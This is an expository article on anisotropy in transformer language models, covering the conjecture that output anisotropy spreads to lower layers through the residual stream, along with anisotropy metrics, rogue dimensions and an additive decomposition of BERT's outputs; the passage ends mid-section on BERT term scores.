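# Additive Structure in Transformers and the Spread of Anisotropy to Lower Layers

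## The claim, and the parts of a transformer it concerns

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, represents each piece of its input as a vector and revises that vector by adding the outputs of its components to it, one after another. The vectors inside trained transformers are often anisotropic, meaning that they are concentrated in a few directions instead of spread evenly over all of them. In *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) expected anisotropy at a transformer's output to spread down to its lower layers because the transformer works mostly by addition.

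The remark takes up part of one sentence in the paper's limitations section. The paper itself is about clusters: it argues that a set of vectors cannot be perfectly isotropic and also fall into tight groups by label. The derivation covers a linear classifier, and Mickus and colleagues concede that most modern classifiers are deep and non-linear. They then say what they would expect of deep networks anyway. The expectation has three steps:

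1. A neural network that learns to classify will tend to have anisotropic representations at its output.
2. The structure of a transformer is for the most part additive.
3. So anisotropy should spread to the bottom layers, the ones nearest the input, "to some extent".

Their confidence varies from line to line. They "strongly conjecture" the claim about outputs and have closely related evidence, since isotropy fell when they optimized sets of word and sentence vectors for classification. For additivity, they cite seven earlier papers, most of which split a transformer's vectors or predictions into contributions. They neither derive the conclusion nor measure it. They could not have measured it in their experiments, because they optimized the output vectors directly, as free points, without changing the network that had produced them, so there were no inner layers to examine.

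Mickus and colleagues expected less anisotropy inside normalizing flows, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models, which turn random noise into images or other data. Part of these networks' input is random and isotropic, which "likely limits" how anisotropic their inner representations are.

The conjecture does not specify what "spread" means. When a transformer runs, it computes from the bottom up, so nothing at the output can travel down to an earlier layer. Anisotropy could still reach the lower layers through training, since the corrections to a network's weights pass from the output back toward the input. "Spread" could also have a looser sense, in which a lopsided total is a sign of lopsided summands. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) argues for an effect in the upward direction, in which directions favoured early in training build up from lower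 layers to higher ones as each layer adds to the last.

Inner layers are often anisotropic when measured. For instance, *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2 in every layer of every speech model in its sample, whereas evenly spread vectors would average close to zero. It is harder to establish why inner layers are anisotropic and whether addition has much to do with it.

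### From tokens to the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix $W_E$ has one row of $d$ numbers for each vocabulary entry, which is the token's starting vector. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer for machine translation with $d = 512$ and added a second vector to each embedding to mark the token's position. A token's row in $W_E$ doesn't depend on context, so "bank" gets the same row in "river bank" and "bank loan", and the layers above have to distinguish the two meanings.

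Each layer consists of two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. It has several heads working side by side, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head for token $i$ as

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, h_j W_V W_O .$$

Here $h_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$, the vector that represents it at that layer, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. The head computes them by comparing token $i$ with itself and each earlier token, so they depend on the text. The sublayer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs.

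The feed-forward sublayer processes each token separately. In the original design it computes $\max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$, where the maximum sets negative entries to zero. Without that step the sublayer would be a linear map plus a constant.

A residual connection runs around each sublayer. If $l$ counts sublayers and $f_l$ stands for whatever sublayer $l$ computes, then, leaving normalization aside for a moment,

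$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l).$$

(For attention, $f_l$ also depends on the hidden states of other tokens, which the notation hides.) The sublayer does not replace the hidden state but adds a correction to it. The sequence of hidden states that results for one token is the residual stream. Applying the rule repeatedly gives

$$h_l = h_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} f_i(h_i),$$

so that every hidden state is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all the sublayers below. This is the sense in which a transformer is additive.

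Some layers add much more than others. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) defines a layer's contribution as the hidden state after it minus the hidden state before it. In Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the size of these contributions relative to the residual stream drops sharply near the middle of the network and stays low until the last few layers. Where a layer adds little, the hidden states before and after it must point in nearly the same directions, so any anisotropy in one will show up in the other. This argument is weakest for the last few layers, just below the output, where contributions are no longer small.

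Some recent models have given up the plain sum. Kimi Team's *Attention Residuals* (2026) objects that the standard rule gives every earlier output a fixed weight of one, and proposes

$$h_l = \sum_i \alpha_{i \to l}\, v_i ,$$

where $v_i$ is the embedding or an earlier sublayer's output and the weights $\alpha_{i \to l}$ are positive, sum to one and depend on the input. Kimi has since built K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on this design. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a different change, in which each token has several parallel residual streams and a learned matrix mixes them at every step. The matrix has no negative entries, and each of its rows and columns sums to one, which keeps the mixing from amplifying the signal. In both designs a hidden state is still a weighted sum of sublayer outputs, so additivity survives in a looser form. The tools built on it may not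 survive so easily. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to several.

### Normalization before or after the sublayer

The simple update rule leaves out layer normalization, an operation that keeps the numbers in a range where training is stable. For a vector $v$ whose entries have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it computes

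$$\mathrm{LN}(v) = \gamma\,\frac{v-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta ,$$

with a learned scale $\gamma$ and a learned shift $\beta$ for each coordinate. Many current models, Llama 2 among them, use a variant that skips the subtraction of the mean.

The original transformer normalizes after the addition, as does BERT, a widely studied 2018 model from Google. This arrangement is called post-norm:

$$h_{l+1} = \mathrm{LN}\big(h_l + f_l(h_l)\big).$$

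The alternative, pre-norm, normalizes only the sublayer's input:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l\big(\mathrm{LN}(h_l)\big),$$

with one final normalization just before the prediction. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, explained why the choice matters for training. At the start of training a post-norm model has large gradients near its output, so engineers have to begin with tiny steps and increase them gradually, a procedure known as warm-up. On a German-to-English translation task, a post-norm model reached a BLEU score (a standard measure of translation quality) of about 34 with warm-up and 8.45 without. Pre-norm models had well-behaved gradients and could do without it. Pre-norm has since become the dominant choice. A newer option, peri-norm, normalizes both what goes into a sublayer and what comes out, as *Stability of Transformers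 under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes.

How literally to take "additive" in the conjecture depends on where normalization is placed, and the phrase "for the most part additive" has to cover both exact and inexact cases. In a pre-norm model, the sum is exact at every layer below the final normalization, so a vector added by an early sublayer remains an unchanged term of the total near the top. The same is true of peri-norm models, because the extra normalization changes each term before it is added and leaves the running total alone. In a post-norm model, every later sublayer rescales the whole total by a factor that depends on everything in it, so an early contribution has been altered by the time it reaches the top.

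Pre-norm has its own drawback. Nothing shrinks the total, so the hidden states grow in proportion to depth, according to the Kimi Team, and each new layer contributes a smaller share of the total.

### The output projection and tied embeddings

At the top of the network, an output matrix $W_U$ turns the last hidden state into one score for each vocabulary entry, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Each score is the dot product of the hidden state and one column of $W_U$. A language model therefore ends in a linear classifier whose classes are its vocabulary entries (about 37,000 in the English-German system of Vaswani and colleagues), so a claim about classifiers applies to language models too.

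Input and output embeddings are tied when they use the same matrix, so that $W_U = W_E^\top$. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, recommended tying for the recurrent networks of the time, and the original transformer adopted it. Tying saves memory, especially in small models. In Pythia 70M, a small research model that does not tie, the two matrices contain over 73% of all parameters. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, list GPT-2, BERT and Gemma among the models that tie, and Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 among those that do not. Qwen3 models tie their embeddings at sizes up to 4 billion parameters, but not from 8 billion up.

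Tying lets the output affect the bottom of the network without involving addition, because any change that training makes to the matrix for prediction also changes $h_0$. The matrix's output role seems to shape it more than its input role does. Press and Wolf showed that at each training step the output role changes every row of the matrix, while the input role changes only the row of the current input word. Lopardo and colleagues compared two training runs of OLMo-1B, one tied and one untied. After the best linear alignment, the tied matrix had a mean cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied output matrix and 0.525 with the untied input matrix. The runs also used different versions of the training data, but the result held for a second pair of models. Anisotropy in the bottom layer of a tied model is therefore weak evidence for the conjecture, since the shared matrix might account for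 it.

It is unclear whether tying makes vectors more anisotropic. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) compares tied and untied versions of very small OLMo models and finds the tied embeddings more isotropic. *Representational Capacity* (2026), a survey of existing models, suggests the opposite, since nearly all the models whose token vectors are far from mutually orthogonal are tied. Neither result seems enough to settle the question, because the survey cannot separate tying from other differences between models, and the controlled comparison covers only models far smaller than those in ordinary use.

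### Why the geometry of inner layers matters

Many applications compare texts by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is the cosine of the angle between them. If all the vectors share a strong common direction, every pair looks similar. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an extreme case in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer and carries a running state from token to token. The final states for ten sentences on unrelated topics, such as cats and quantum mechanics, had a mean cosine of 0.9999. Averaging the same model's token outputs instead gave a mean of 0.453, with clear variation between pairs. So whether a similarity score is informative can depend on which internal vector is used. Mickus and colleagues cite findings that more isotropic vectors help with document retrieval and with comparing sentences across languages, both of which depend on fine gradations of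 similarity.

Interpretability research, which studies what a network computes internally, relies on the same geometry. The logit lens, a common tool, applies the output matrix to a hidden state from an inner layer to show which tokens the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) does this at every layer, treating each hidden state as if it came from the final layer. The method depends on inner and final layers using their directions in the same way, which they often don't. The tuned lens refines it by learning a separate correction for each layer.

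Anisotropy also changes how surprising a given cosine is. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) looks for adjacent layers that add opposing vectors to the residual stream, which it defines as vectors with a cosine below −0.1. In a Llama model with $d = 4096$, the vectors that a given layer adds cluster in roughly 500 to 800 dimensions, so the study could not treat unrelated contributions as evenly spread random directions. Instead, it measured the cosine between adjacent layers' contributions on different tokens and found a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.033. Evenly spread random directions would give a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016. A cosine of −0.1 is therefore about three standard deviations from the mean, rather than the more than six that isotropy would imply.

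## What anisotropy means and how it is measured

Researchers define isotropy in two ways. A set of vectors is isotropic in direction if its members are equally likely to point any way from the origin. It is isotropic in variance if it varies by the same amount in every dimension around its mean, wherever that mean lies. A round cloud centred on the origin meets both definitions, but one centred elsewhere meets only the second. A layer can be extremely anisotropic by one definition and isotropic by the other. Mickus and colleagues introduce isotropy in terms of directions but measure it by variance, so it isn't obvious which kind of anisotropy they expect to spread to lower layers.

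### Mean cosine and the common offset

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy by the mean cosine,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\cos(x,y)\big],$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the hidden states of two randomly chosen words at the same layer. Evenly spread directions give 0, and vectors that all point the same way give 1. Ethayarajh estimated the value separately for each layer and used it as a baseline for other similarities. If random words average 0, two occurrences of "dog" with a cosine of 0.95 are nearly identical. If random words average 0.99, the same two occurrences are less alike than a random pair.

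A short calculation shows what the mean cosine depends on. Write each hidden state as $x = m + e$, where $m$ is the layer's mean vector (the common offset) and $e$ is the token's own deviation, which averages to zero. Let $V$ be the total variance, the average of $|e|^2$. For two independently drawn hidden states,

$$\mathbb{E}[x\cdot y] = |m|^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}|x|^2 = |m|^2 + V .$$

The deviations drop out of the dot product because they are independent and average to zero. If all the vectors have similar norms, dividing each dot product by $|x||y|$ is nearly the same as dividing by $|m|^2 + V$, and so

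$$\text{mean cosine} \approx \frac{|m|^2}{|m|^2 + V}.$$

The mean cosine therefore compares the size of the offset with the total variance, regardless of how that variance is divided among the dimensions. The approximation gets worse when a few tokens have much larger norms than the rest, as tokens with massive activations do.

A related measure is the norm of the mean vector divided by the mean of the norms, $|m| / \mathbb{E}|x|$. When the vectors have similar norms, this ratio is roughly the square root of the mean cosine, so it adds little information. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, report both measures for three models trained on code, and the values are consistent with this approximation. In CodeLlama, the lowest mean cosine of any layer is 0.74, whose square root is 0.86, and the lowest norm ratio is 0.85.

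The formula also explains why averaged vectors tend to look more anisotropic than the individual token vectors. Averaging $n$ independent token vectors leaves $m$ unchanged and divides $V$ by $n$. If a layer's tokens have a mean cosine of 0.885, averages of ten such tokens would have a mean cosine of 0.987. Tokens in a real sentence are not independent, which weakens the effect, but figures for sentence vectors and tokens are still not directly comparable.

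### How evenly the variance is spread

Variance-based measures usually start by subtracting $m$, then use the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ of the covariance matrix. These eigenvalues are the variances along perpendicular directions called the principal components. The first component is the direction in which the cloud varies most. If all the eigenvalues are equal, the cloud is isotropic by the variance definition.

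The simplest such measure is the share of variance in the first component. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, compute it from the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the centred data as $\sigma_1^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^2$. Ethayarajh used the same ratio without centring, which gives a different quantity because the first singular direction mostly aligns with $m$ when the offset is large.

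Other measures use the whole spectrum. The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions the cloud really occupies:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

It equals 1 when all the variance lies in one direction and $d$ when the variance is equal in every direction. Effective rank has the same range but uses the entropy of the variance shares, which makes it more sensitive to a long tail of small eigenvalues. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how similar language models' answers are, reports both on centred vectors because the mean direction would otherwise dominate the spectrum.

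Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, proposed the measure that Mickus and colleagues use. The procedure rotates the data onto its principal components, collects the variances in a vector, rescales that vector to length $\sqrt{d}$ and takes its distance from the vector of all ones, which stands for perfect evenness. Some further rescaling turns the distance into a score between 0 and 1, chosen so that a cloud spread evenly over $k$ of $d$ dimensions scores $(k-1)/(d-1)$. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* reduces a close variant of the score to a one-line formula, and the same algebra works for the original:

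$$\mathrm{IsoScore} = \frac{\mathrm{PR} - 1}{d - 1}.$$

IsoScore is thus the participation ratio on a fixed scale, which can make sizeable differences look small. With 4,096 dimensions, an IsoScore of 0.01 corresponds to a participation ratio of about 42.

*Compression Hacking* (Zang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) measures anisotropy with the condition number, $\lambda_1/\lambda_d$, which it derives from an older measure by approximation. This ratio depends only on the largest and smallest eigenvalues, and the smallest is the hardest to estimate. The paper also has to add a small constant to every eigenvalue to keep the ratio finite.

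### Two clouds in 100 dimensions

Clouds A and B are Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions. Cloud A has variance 1 in every coordinate and an offset of norm 30. Its total variance is 100 and its squared offset is 900, so the mean cosine between its vectors is about 900/1000, or 0.9. Cloud B has no offset, and its variance is 900 in one coordinate and 1 in each of the other 99. Every vector is as likely as its mirror image through the origin, so positive and negative cosines cancel and the mean is 0.

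| Measure | Cloud A | Cloud B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0.90 | 0 |
| Norm of the mean ÷ mean norm | 0.95 | 0 |
| Variance share of first component, centred | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| The same ratio, not centred | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Participation ratio | 100 | 1.2 |
| Effective rank | 100 | 2.2 |
| IsoScore | 1 | 0.002 |
| Condition number | 1 | 900 |
| Components needed for 98% of variance | 98 | 81 |

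Measured by mean cosine, Cloud A is severely anisotropic and Cloud B is perfectly isotropic, but IsoScore gives the opposite result. Individual cosines in Cloud B can be extreme even though their mean is 0. For example, two vectors 30 units out along the long axis have a cosine of about 0.9 if they are on the same side and about −0.9 if they are on opposite sides.

Two rows of the table can mislead. Without centring, the first component's share is 0.90 for both clouds, but for unrelated reasons. The number of components needed for 98% of the variance is also nearly the same, because the 99 small dimensions of Cloud B together hold a tenth of its variance. With a threshold of 90%, Cloud A would need 90 components and Cloud B only one.

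Trained models show similar contrasts. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B, but reaching 98% of the variance took 3,477 components in OPT and 2 in Qwen. In both models, the vectors share an offset that is much larger than their variation around it. That variation spans thousands of directions in OPT and stays close to a plane in Qwen.

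### Four properties with one name

"Anisotropy" can refer to a common offset, a few stretched dimensions, low effective rank or separate clusters. Cloud A has only a common offset, so subtracting the mean would make it isotropic under either definition. Cloud B has a stretched dimension, which subtracting the mean would not change.

Stretched dimensions lower the effective rank, but the effective rank can also be low without them. Suppose a cloud of points has equal variance in 10 of its 100 dimensions and none in the other 90. Its participation ratio is 10 and its IsoScore is 0.09, but none of the ten dimensions is stretched relative to the others, so the first principal component has only a tenth of the variance.

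Clusters are harder to detect. If we replace Cloud B with two round clusters of equal size, each with variance 1 in every coordinate and centred about 30 units from the origin on opposite sides, the covariance matrix and every entry in the table's last column stay the same. To find the clusters, we have to look at distances between points. Mickus and colleagues do this with silhouette scores, which compare a point's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group.

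Clusters do not always make the variance uneven, either. If there is one tight cluster at each end of every axis in 100 dimensions, all equally large and equally far from the origin, the 200 clusters are well separated and the IsoScore is 1. This is a counterexample to the general claim by Mickus and colleagues that clusters and isotropy exclude each other. Their derivation equates raising IsoScore with raising the total squared distance between points, but doubling every distance leaves IsoScore unchanged. Clusters and isotropy do conflict when there are few groups. If $k$ groups have each shrunk to a point, they span at most $k-1$ dimensions, so the vectors of a classifier with two labels would lie on a line. A language model usually has far more vocabulary entries than dimensions, so it does not face this limit.

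### Rogue dimensions

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, asked which coordinates produce the high mean cosines of language models. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate,

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{|u||v|},$$

so the mean cosine splits exactly into contributions from each coordinate. They computed the contributions from 500,000 token pairs in four models with 768 dimensions each. In the eleventh layer of XLNet, a single dimension supplied 99.6% of a mean cosine of 0.981. One dimension supplied 88% of the total in BERT's eleventh layer, and three supplied 97% in GPT-2's last. Timkey and van Schijndel call these rogue dimensions. XLNet's had an average value of 180 in the last layer, where the other coordinates averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

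A rogue dimension with a large but steady value does limited harm. It adds about the same amount to every cosine, so the other dimensions still determine which pairs are more similar than others. A dimension with a large variance determines this instead, even if its mean is zero and the mean cosine does not reveal the problem. To distinguish these cases, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top contributors and measured how well cosines computed from the remaining dimensions accounted for the original ones. In GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines explained 82% of the original variation after one dimension was deleted, but only 23% after three were deleted. In BERT's eleventh layer, deleting one dimension reduced this figure to 5%.

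The predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed when Timkey and van Schijndel set the same dimensions to zero. To correct for these dimensions, they standardize the vectors by subtracting the mean and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. Cosines then agreed better with human judgements of word similarity in all but BERT's early layers. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also have very high variance.

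They conclude that anisotropy is an artefact of a few coordinates and not a global property of the space. That seems too strong. Rotating the space would spread the same offset over all 768 coordinates without changing any cosine, so an offset along one axis is just as real. The result does show that transformers treat some coordinates specially, which is plausible because layer normalization has a separate learned scale for each coordinate.

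Later work supports the practical point. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested nineteen text encoders to see when other similarity measures match labelled similarities better than cosine does. The share of variance in the largest coordinate predicted their advantage over cosine with a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.69 for mean cosine and about 0.55 for IsoScore and the participation ratio. GPT-2 inflates the differences between these predictors because 41% of its variance is in one coordinate, and the differences are smaller when encoders are only ranked. Removing the ten largest principal components from the nine most affected encoders raised cosine's average rank correlation with the labels from 0.324 to 0.417. It also narrowed the gap between cosine and the other similarity measures much more than removing ten random directions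 did.

### The dispute over mean cosine

Rudman and colleagues argue that mean cosine does not measure isotropy. Two of their six tests require that a score stay the same when all the points are shifted by the same vector, and that it rise linearly with the number of dimensions in use. Their metric, IsoScore, passed all six tests, while mean cosine passed only the test of invariance under rotation. Subtracting the mean from any set of points makes it look isotropic by mean cosine but leaves its variance as uneven as before.

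All six tests, however, follow from the variance definition. They show that mean cosine does not measure evenness of variance, but the offset still matters to anyone who compares texts by raw cosine, and IsoScore does not measure it. Rudman and colleagues also found lower mean cosines than earlier studies and suggest that those studies sampled too few pairs, sometimes only 1,000. But the average of 1,000 independent cosines has a standard error of at most about 0.03, so sampling noise can explain only small differences.

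Training can change mean cosine and IsoScore separately. Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, trained nine current models further on African languages, penalizing high cosines in some runs and low IsoScore in others. The cosine penalty lowered the final layer's mean cosine by between 0.18 and 0.69, while IsoScore fell by at most 0.011. In Qwen3 8B, the model with the largest drop in cosine, IsoScore was unchanged to three decimal places. The IsoScore penalty raised IsoScore in every model, by up to 0.029, and changed the mean cosine by less than 0.1 in either direction.

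Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting a mean cosine together with a count of effective dimensions, which would separate Cloud A from Cloud B. Papers that go on using cosines usually correct for the baseline. Ethayarajh subtracts it, and Diera and colleagues subtract the mean vector from every representation before they compare programming languages by cosine. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, rescale a raw cosine $s$ by the layer's random-pair average $\mu$:

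$$\tilde{s} = \frac{s-\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

If norms are similar and deviations are roughly perpendicular to the offset, this rescaling is nearly equivalent to centring. Substituting the earlier expressions for $s$ and $\mu$ gives $e_1 \cdot e_2 / V$, which is about the cosine of the two centred vectors. The rescaling needs care when $\mu$ is close to 1, because at $\mu = 0.99$ it magnifies every difference a hundredfold. Park and colleagues return to raw values when they plot results layer by layer. None of these corrections changes anything for Cloud B, where both $m$ and $\mu$ are zero.

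Neither mean cosine nor IsoScore records which directions dominate. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* notes that IsoScore gives two covariance matrices with the same eigenvalues the same score, even if their largest components are perpendicular. Equal scores at the top and bottom of a network could therefore mean that the same directions dominate in both layers, as one would expect if anisotropy had spread between them, or that each layer has a separate anisotropy.

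## Writing a hidden state as a sum of component outputs

*How to Dissect a Muppet* (Mickus, Paperno and Constant, 2022) rewrites BERT's output vectors as a sum of four terms: one for the input, one for attention, one for the feed-forward sublayers and one for the biases, which are constant vectors that the network learns to add at various points. It also suggests that the bias term causes part of BERT's anisotropy. Mickus was also first author of the paper that made the conjecture two years later, which cites this work among its seven sources for additivity. The algebra is simpler in a pre-norm model, because normalization does not change the running total.

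### The sum in a pre-norm model

In a pre-norm model, the last hidden state is exactly the embedding plus every sublayer's output. Each output is the vector that the sublayer produced when the model ran on a particular text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses this sum to decompose small transformers.

The terms of this sum can be split further. Programs usually concatenate the outputs of a layer's attention heads and multiply the result by one matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head, which turns the product into a sum of one vector per head. A model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer then has 157 terms: the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 feed-forward outputs. Ferrando and colleagues also split each feed-forward output into one term per neuron, since each neuron's activation multiplies one fixed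 row of the sublayer's output matrix.

A later sublayer can add a vector that points against an earlier one and cancels it, so a component's direction may be hard to find in the total even though its output remains a term in the sum. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) infers from the additive update that the stream preserves information as it accumulates, but the update alone does not guarantee this. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads cancel earlier outputs. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* measured the cosine between each layer's contribution and the stream it joins. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine is near zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few, and then largely negative until about the middle of the network, where it turns positive again.

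In a pre-norm model, several learned constants form a bias term that is identical for all tokens at a given layer. A sublayer's output bias is the same vector for every token. The bias that a head adds to each token's value vector also comes out the same for all tokens, because the head averages with weights that sum to one, which leaves a constant unchanged. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) makes both points about GPT-2. The learned shift $\beta$ of the normalization before an attention sublayer passes through the head in the same way. The resulting bias term contributes only to the common offset, so it can raise the mean cosine but can't change IsoScore.

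### How normalization distributes over a sum

BERT and two later models of the same type, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, are post-norm, while the newer ModernBERT is pre-norm, according to *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026). The decomposition therefore has to pass through every normalization in BERT.

Suppose the vector entering a normalization is a sum $a + b$. Write $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ for the averages of their entries and $\mathbf 1$ for the vector of all ones. Then

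$$\mathrm{LN}(a+b) = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\odot(a - \bar a\,\mathbf 1) + \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\odot(b - \bar b\,\mathbf 1) + \beta ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Subtracting the mean distributes over the sum because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Multiplying by the learned scale $\gamma$ distributes as well. The one obstacle is $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the entries of $a+b$, which is not the sum of the two separate standard deviations.

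Treating $\sigma$ as a known number avoids this problem. Once the model has run on a text, each normalization has divided each token's vector by a particular value, say 1.3. With that value held fixed, the rest of the normalization is a linear map plus a constant. Ferrando and colleagues write the map as a matrix. The resulting sum is exact for this token in this text, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if $a$ changed, because $\sigma$ would then change too.

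Subtracting the mean often has little effect. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, point out that it removes a vector's component along $\mathbf 1$. They ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models, not including BERT, and found that the hidden states already had almost no component in that direction on average.

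The following two-dimensional example uses the variant of normalization that divides by the root mean square of the entries without first subtracting the mean, since subtracting it would turn every two-dimensional vector into a multiple of $(1,-1)$. Let the embedding be $(2, 4)$, the attention output $(4, -4)$ and the attention sublayer's bias $(1, 1)$. Their sum is $(7, 1)$, whose root mean square is $\sqrt{(49+1)/2} = 5$. Let the learned scale be $(1, 2)$ and the learned shift $(0.6, 0.6)$. The normalization divides the sum by 5, doubles the second coordinate and adds the shift, which gives $(2.0, 1.0)$.

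Applying the same division and doubling to each part separately gives

- $(0.4, 1.6)$ for the embedding,
- $(0.8, -1.6)$ for attention,
- $(0.2, 0.4)$ for the sublayer's bias, or $(0.8, 1.0)$ with the shift included.

These three vectors add up to $(2.0, 1.0)$. If the attention output were twice as large, the root mean square would rise from 5 to about 8.06, and the embedding's part would shrink to $(0.25, 0.99)$ even though the embedding had not changed.

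### Four terms for BERT

The general derivation repeats this step for every sublayer. Let $D_\lambda$ stand for multiplication by $\gamma_\lambda/\sigma_\lambda$ at sublayer $\lambda$, let $\mu_\lambda$ be the mean that its normalization subtracts, and let $S_\lambda$ be the sublayer's output. The first two sublayers compute

$$h_1 = D_1(h_0 + S_1 - \mu_1\mathbf 1) + \beta_1, \qquad h_2 = D_2(h_1 + S_2 - \mu_2\mathbf 1) + \beta_2 .$$

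Sublayer 1 is attention and sublayer 2 is feed-forward. Split each output into a part without its bias and the bias itself, so that $S_1 = \tilde a_1 + b_1$ and $S_2 = \tilde f_1 + b_2$. Substituting the first equation into the second and sorting the pieces gives $h_2 = \mathbf i + \mathbf h + \mathbf f + \mathbf c$, with

$$\mathbf i = D_2D_1h_0, \qquad \mathbf h = D_2D_1\tilde a_1, \qquad \mathbf f = D_2\tilde f_1,$$

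$$\mathbf c = D_2D_1(b_1 - \mu_1\mathbf 1) + D_2(\beta_1 + b_2 - \mu_2\mathbf 1) + \beta_2 .$$

(The bold $\mathbf h$ is the attention term, not a hidden state.) Each further layer multiplies all the existing pieces by two more factors $D$ and adds its own attention output, feed-forward output and biases. After the last layer, the output embedding of a token is

$$\mathbf e = \mathbf i + \mathbf h + \mathbf f + \mathbf c ,$$

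the formula of Mickus, Paperno and Constant. They compared the vectors rebuilt from it with BERT's actual output, and the entries agreed to within $10^{-7}$. This confirms that the algebra is right, but it has no bearing on whether the four terms are a useful way to divide the vector.

A feed-forward sublayer has one bias inside its non-linear step and another at its output. The inner bias has to stay in $\mathbf f$ because it can't be separated from the result of that step. The term $\mathbf c$ also contains the subtracted means, which are not biases and depend on the token. One could instead subtract each part's mean from that part, as in the formula for $\mathrm{LN}(a+b)$, which would change the terms but not their total.

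The formula also shows that early contributions pass through more normalizations than late ones. BERT base has 12 layers with two sublayers each, and an extra normalization right after the embedding. The embedding therefore passes through all 25 normalizations, while the last feed-forward output passes through only one. If each normalization multiplied its input by 0.9, the embedding would keep about 7% of its length and the last feed-forward output 90%. The real factors vary, and some may be above 1.

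### Scoring each term

To compare the terms, Mickus, Paperno and Constant give each term $\mathbf t$ an importance score,

$$\mathrm{score}(\mathbf t) = \frac{\mathbf e\cdot\mathbf t}{|\mathbf e|^2} .$$

The scores of the four terms sum to 1, because the dot product distributes over addition:

$$\frac{\mathbf e\cdot\mathbf i + \mathbf e\cdot\mathbf h + \mathbf e\cdot\mathbf f + \mathbf e\cdot\mathbf c}{|\mathbf e|^2} = \frac{\mathbf e\cdot\mathbf e}{|\mathbf e|^2} = 1 .$$

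Mickus and Vázquez (2023) note in *Why bother with geometry?* that the score also equals the cosine between the term and the total, multiplied by the ratio of the term's length to the total's. A term therefore scores high if it is long and points in the same direction as the total. The scores in the two-dimensional example are as follows.

| Part | Vector | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.4, 1.6) | 1.65 | 0.48 |
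| Attention | (0.8, −1.6) | 1.79 | 0 |
| Biases | (0.8, 1.0) | 1.28 | 0.52 |
| Total | (2.0, 1.0) | 2.24 | 1 |

The attention term is the longest of the three, but its score is zero because it is perpendicular to the total. Without it, the other two add up to $(1.2, 2.6)$, which points almost 40 degrees away from the total. A term that points against the total has a negative score, and the other scores then sum to more than 1. Calling a score a percentage of the vector is therefore a little loose, though the BERT results are easiest to read that way.

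Those results come from BERT base, run on 10,000 English sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, or nearly 900,000 tokens. The same formula works at every layer, so Mickus, Paperno and Constant could follow the average scores upward through the network:

- The input term dominates in the lowest layers and falls to 0.045 at the last one.
- The attention term never averages above 0.3 at any layer.
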